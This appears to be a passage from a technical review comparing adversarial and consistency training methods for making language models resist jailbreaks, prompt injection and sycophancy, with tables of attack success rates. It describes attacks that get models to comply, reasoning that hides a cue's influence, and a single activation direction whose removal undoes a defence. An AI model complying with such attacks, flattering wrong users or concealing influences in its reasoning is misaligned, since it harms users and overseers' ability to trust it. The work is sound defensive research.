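Training on rewritten text stopped rewriting attacks but not GCG, while training with embedding perturbations worked better against GCG than against rewriting. Because the two methods had different weaknesses, combining them reduced worst-case attack success far more than either did alone. MixAT also answered many more harmless requests than DualAT, so perturbing the rewritten text itself helped on this model.

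The pattern was similar on Llama-3-8B, where the worst case was 70.0% for training on rewritten text, 82.5% for training on embeddings and 25.0% for MixAT. But the model trained with MixAT answered only 40.0% of the harmless requests, compared with 84.4% for the model trained on rewritten text alone. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, the worst case was 82.5% for training on embeddings and 7.5% for MixAT.

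These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 40 harmful requests. A measured rate of 15% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 29%.

Embedding-space training also ran for more steps than MixAT, 760 compared with 300. On the same two graphics cards, a step took about 32 seconds for embeddings alone and 48 seconds for MixAT, so MixAT took less time overall only because it ran for fewer steps.

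The results for latent adversarial training are harder to interpret. One version left Zephyr's worst case at 97.5%. Another lowered it to 52.5%, but the model's MMLU score fell to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. On Llama-3-8B, the model released by the method's developers had a worst case of 40.0%, while a version retrained with public code for the *MixAT* comparison had 67.5%. The retrained versions may have been poorly tuned, so these results aren't good evidence that perturbing deeper layers works worse than perturbing embeddings.

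### Training on a wider range of prompts

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that adversarial training searches thoroughly around each training prompt but uses too few prompts, so a model can resist an elaborate token attack and still answer a harmful request rephrased in the past tense. They gave all the models they trained the same number of parameter updates.

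They fill this gap with a diffusion language model, which can complete missing text at any position. They fix the beginning of a harmful reply and use the diffusion model to generate prompts that might naturally come before it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were defending. Their method, distributional adversarial training, then perturbs the embeddings of those prompts. They limited the number of attack steps instead of setting a perturbation bound.

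The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on 100 requests from a different dataset. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt, and inpainting uses prompts from the diffusion model. The worst case also includes GCG, PAIR and repeated direct requests.

| Training | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Worst case | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Generated prompts only | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
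| Embedding perturbations only | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Both | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |

The rows for generated prompts, embedding perturbations and both are the most informative because they show the two parts of the method separately and together. Each part alone left a worst case of 88%, and combining them lowered it to 36%. On Qwen2.5-14B, adding generated prompts to embedding perturbations lowered the worst case from 93% to 18%, but it also lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 54.4% to 46.4%.

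Nearly all of this advantage over embedding-space training comes from results on the inpainting attack. On Llama-3-8B, the other four attacks together succeeded on at most 17% of requests after training with embedding perturbations alone and at most 18% after the combined training. The inpainting attack draws its prompts from the same kind of generator that supplied the training prompts, so the test favours the combined method.

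Inpainting is still a useful test, because the prompts it generates are ordinary text and often work on several models. It also raises the worst case for MixAT with GCG training on Llama-3-8B from at most 10% to 77% here. The worst case in the method's own evaluation was 15.0%.

Embedding perturbations protected against token attacks, as Fu and Wang's theory would suggest. GCG succeeded only 4% of the time after embedding-only training. But the perturbations gave little protection against prompts far from the training text. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%.

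Other comparisons in this study need more caution. The circuit-breaker model was trained on the same harmless requests that the table uses, so the 67.2% may overstate how rarely it refuses. Matching the number of parameter updates also doesn't account for the work of generating and filtering 100,000 candidate prompts.

### Giving difficult examples more weight

Results can change a great deal even when the perturbation space stays the same. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* keeps the attacks, bounds and training budget of existing embedding-based methods and changes only how training combines the losses. Ordinary training averages them equally. The new method, WARDEN, gives an example with loss $L_i$ a weight proportional to

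$$e^{L_i/\tau}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ puts more weight on difficult examples. For losses of 1 and 3, the weights are 12% and 88% if $\tau=1$, but 45% and 55% if $\tau=10$. WARDEN adjusts $\tau$ during training, either by gradient descent or by solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

Adding WARDEN to standard embedding-space training lowered the average success rate of four attacks on Mistral-7B from 10.0% to 5.6%. Adding it to a variant with a preference-based loss lowered the rate from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama-3-8B, adding it to MixAT lowered the rate from 3.1% to 1.3% and raised the share of 40 simple harmless questions that the model answered from 90% to 100%. The paper describes the computation required as comparable to that of the original methods.

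These averages make the models look safer than they are. On Mistral-7B, GCG alone succeeded 17.5% of the time against the model whose average was 5.6%, so the worst-case success rate is at least 17.5%. Some gains also came with more refusals of harmless questions. One version reduced the average on Llama-3-8B from 6.3% to zero, but it also cut the share of harmless questions answered from 100% to 65%. Solving for $\tau$ at every step reduced the average to 4.5% with no extra refusals.

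A change in weighting that halves attack success could easily hide a difference between spaces or make one appear where none exists. Researchers who compare perturbed text with perturbed activations should therefore use the same loss and weighting for both.

### The same prompts with different training targets

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods that use the same training prompts but try to control different parts of the model's response. The comparison is therefore between training targets, not perturbation spaces. Both methods use prompts altered in ordinary text, and neither adds a perturbation to the activations or searches for the worst one.

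Each training pair has a plain prompt and an altered version of it. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, the altered version might add that the user prefers answer B. For jailbreaks, the altered version wraps a harmful request in a role-play or adds distracting text. The researchers used jailbreak pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the altered one.

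Output consistency training records the model's reply to the plain prompt and trains the model to give the same reply to the altered prompt. Activation consistency training instead minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{t,l}(x_{\text{altered}};\theta)-h_{t,l}(x_{\text{plain}};\theta_0)\big\|^2$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is the residual stream at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ is the original model's parameters. The average covers every layer but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because matching all positions made training unstable.

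Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could reduce sycophancy. They ran Gemma 2 2B on an altered prompt and overwrote its activations with those from the plain prompt, a technique called activation patching. The model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Patching a single layer gave 65%.

The table gives percentages for the original model, output training and activation training, in that order. The jailbreaks are from ClearHarm, and the harmless requests are 105 questions worded like jailbreaks.

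| Model | Sycophancy avoided | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.7 / 64.0 | 54.4 / 2.1 / 16.9 | 95.2 / 92.2 / 93.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 80.0 / 82.4 | 71.3 / 3.5 / 13.5 | 93.3 / 90.5 / 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 74.0 / 73.3 | 88.8 / 33.7 / 72.4 | 98.1 / 92.4 / 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 79.5 / 80.1 | 76.4 / 11.0 / 56.3 | 97.1 / 89.4 / 100 |
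| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 89.2 / 86.7 | 67.8 / 2.9 / 52.2 | 98.1 / 73.1 / 95.2 |

The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally on the Gemma models, but activation training barely changed it on Gemini. On Gemma 2 2B, activation training improved results only about 40% as much as patching did, perhaps because it covered only the shared ending of the prompt, while patching covered the whole prompt.

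Output training was much better at stopping jailbreaks. Activation training hardly changed how often the models answered harmless requests, although Gemini's rate fell from 89.5% to 81.4% on a second set of 86 questions. Output training made Gemini refuse many more harmless requests, partly because of how the researchers chose among training runs, since some other settings gave smaller safety gains with fewer refusals. Activation training was at a disadvantage when a jailbreak added text after the request, because the shared ending then contained little of the request.

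The methods seem to work differently inside the model. In the sycophancy experiments on Gemma 3 4B, output training moved the activations for plain and altered prompts further apart, even as the replies became more alike. Combining the methods on Gemini gave an average jailbreak success rate of 6.6%, no better than the 5.7% for output training alone.

Output training may have another drawback that these scores don't measure. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that it made models less likely to mention a misleading cue in their reasoning even when the cue had changed their answer. This makes the cue's influence harder to notice from the reasoning. They did not test activation training.

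Their alternative rewards only the behaviour of interest. If a model follows the cue in a fraction $p$ of its answers to the altered prompt and gives the same answer to the plain prompt in a fraction $p_0$, each answer receives the reward

$$-(p-p_0)(T-p)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 otherwise. With $p=0.4$ and $p_0=0.05$, following the cue earns −0.21 and not following it earns 0.14. On cues not used in training, this reduced sycophancy at least as much as output training and mostly preserved the model's habit of mentioning the cue. It needed far fewer training questions but more computation.

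### Reasoning models and attackers that adapt

Irpan and colleagues tested jailbreaks that didn't adapt to the trained models. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) repeated the comparison on five models that write out their reasoning before answering. Both methods used the same pairs of prompts, about 100 per model for jailbreaks, plus 100 harmless prompts to preserve ordinary behaviour.

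They also used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker for each defended model. The attacker was a language model, rewarded for each harmful answer it obtained. It had 40 attempts at each request, and the attack counted as successful if any of them worked. The percentages are again for the original model, output training and activation training.

| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Adaptive jailbreaks | MMLU score |
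|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 / 0.0 / 4.5 | 94 / 1 / 1 | 83.1 / 80.7 / 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 / 18.4 / 0.0 | 100 / 30 / 0 | 80.3 / 79.3 / 75.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 / 51.0 / 2.4 | 100 / 36 / 14 | 60.9 / 58.8 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 / 14.3 / 11.2 | 88 / 57 / 33 | 69.6 / 69.2 / 66.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 0.0 / 1.0 | 97 / 15 / 0 | 75.9 / 73.5 / 70.1 |

The ranking reverses for jailbreaks on these reasoning models, where activation training was better than output training against adaptive attacks on four models and equal on the fifth. But activation training also reduced general ability more, lowering MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for output training. MMLU doesn't show whether either method made the models refuse harmless requests more often.

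Adaptive attacks don't fully explain the reversal, because activation training also did better against fixed jailbreaks on three of the five models. The new study used different models, training pairs and safeguards for ordinary behaviour, so we can't tell which change caused the reversal.

The fixed jailbreaks sometimes worked better than the adaptive attacker. Against the output-trained Qwen3-1.7B, they succeeded 51% of the time, while the adaptive attacker succeeded on 36% of requests. A worst-case estimate should therefore include both kinds of attack.

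Prompt injection gave the clearest example of a misleading test, because fixed injections made Qwen3-8B look much more robust than it was. With output training, fixed injections in one benchmark succeeded 2.5% of the time on average, but a trained attacker succeeded on 94.4% of examples within eight tries. Extra tries alone don't explain the increase, since eight independent attempts at 2.5% each would succeed at least once only 18% of the time. With activation training, the corresponding rates were 0.7% and 59.3%, which is better but still weak. On GPT-OSS-20B, output training worked better against fixed injections, while activation training worked better against adaptive ones.

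The exceptions were Gemma-4-E4B and Phi-4-reasoning. Adaptive injections succeeded almost every time against Gemma-4-E4B, whichever training method was used. Phi-4-reasoning resisted them slightly better with output training than with the other method, but its accuracy on the benchmark's ordinary tasks fell from 69.6% to 6.7%.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from when each method acts. Output training covers all the reasoning as well as the answer, so the model may learn to refuse only after safe-sounding reasoning. Activation training usually covers about six tokens just before the reasoning begins. To test this, they replaced the defended models' reasoning with the original model's reasoning in favour of complying. The activation-trained models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the output-trained models often complied.

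They also found that activation training shifted Qwen3-8B's activations roughly along a single direction. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model's activations made that model comply with most of them. Someone who can edit the activations could therefore undo much of the defence, even though an attacker limited to prompts had failed to break it.
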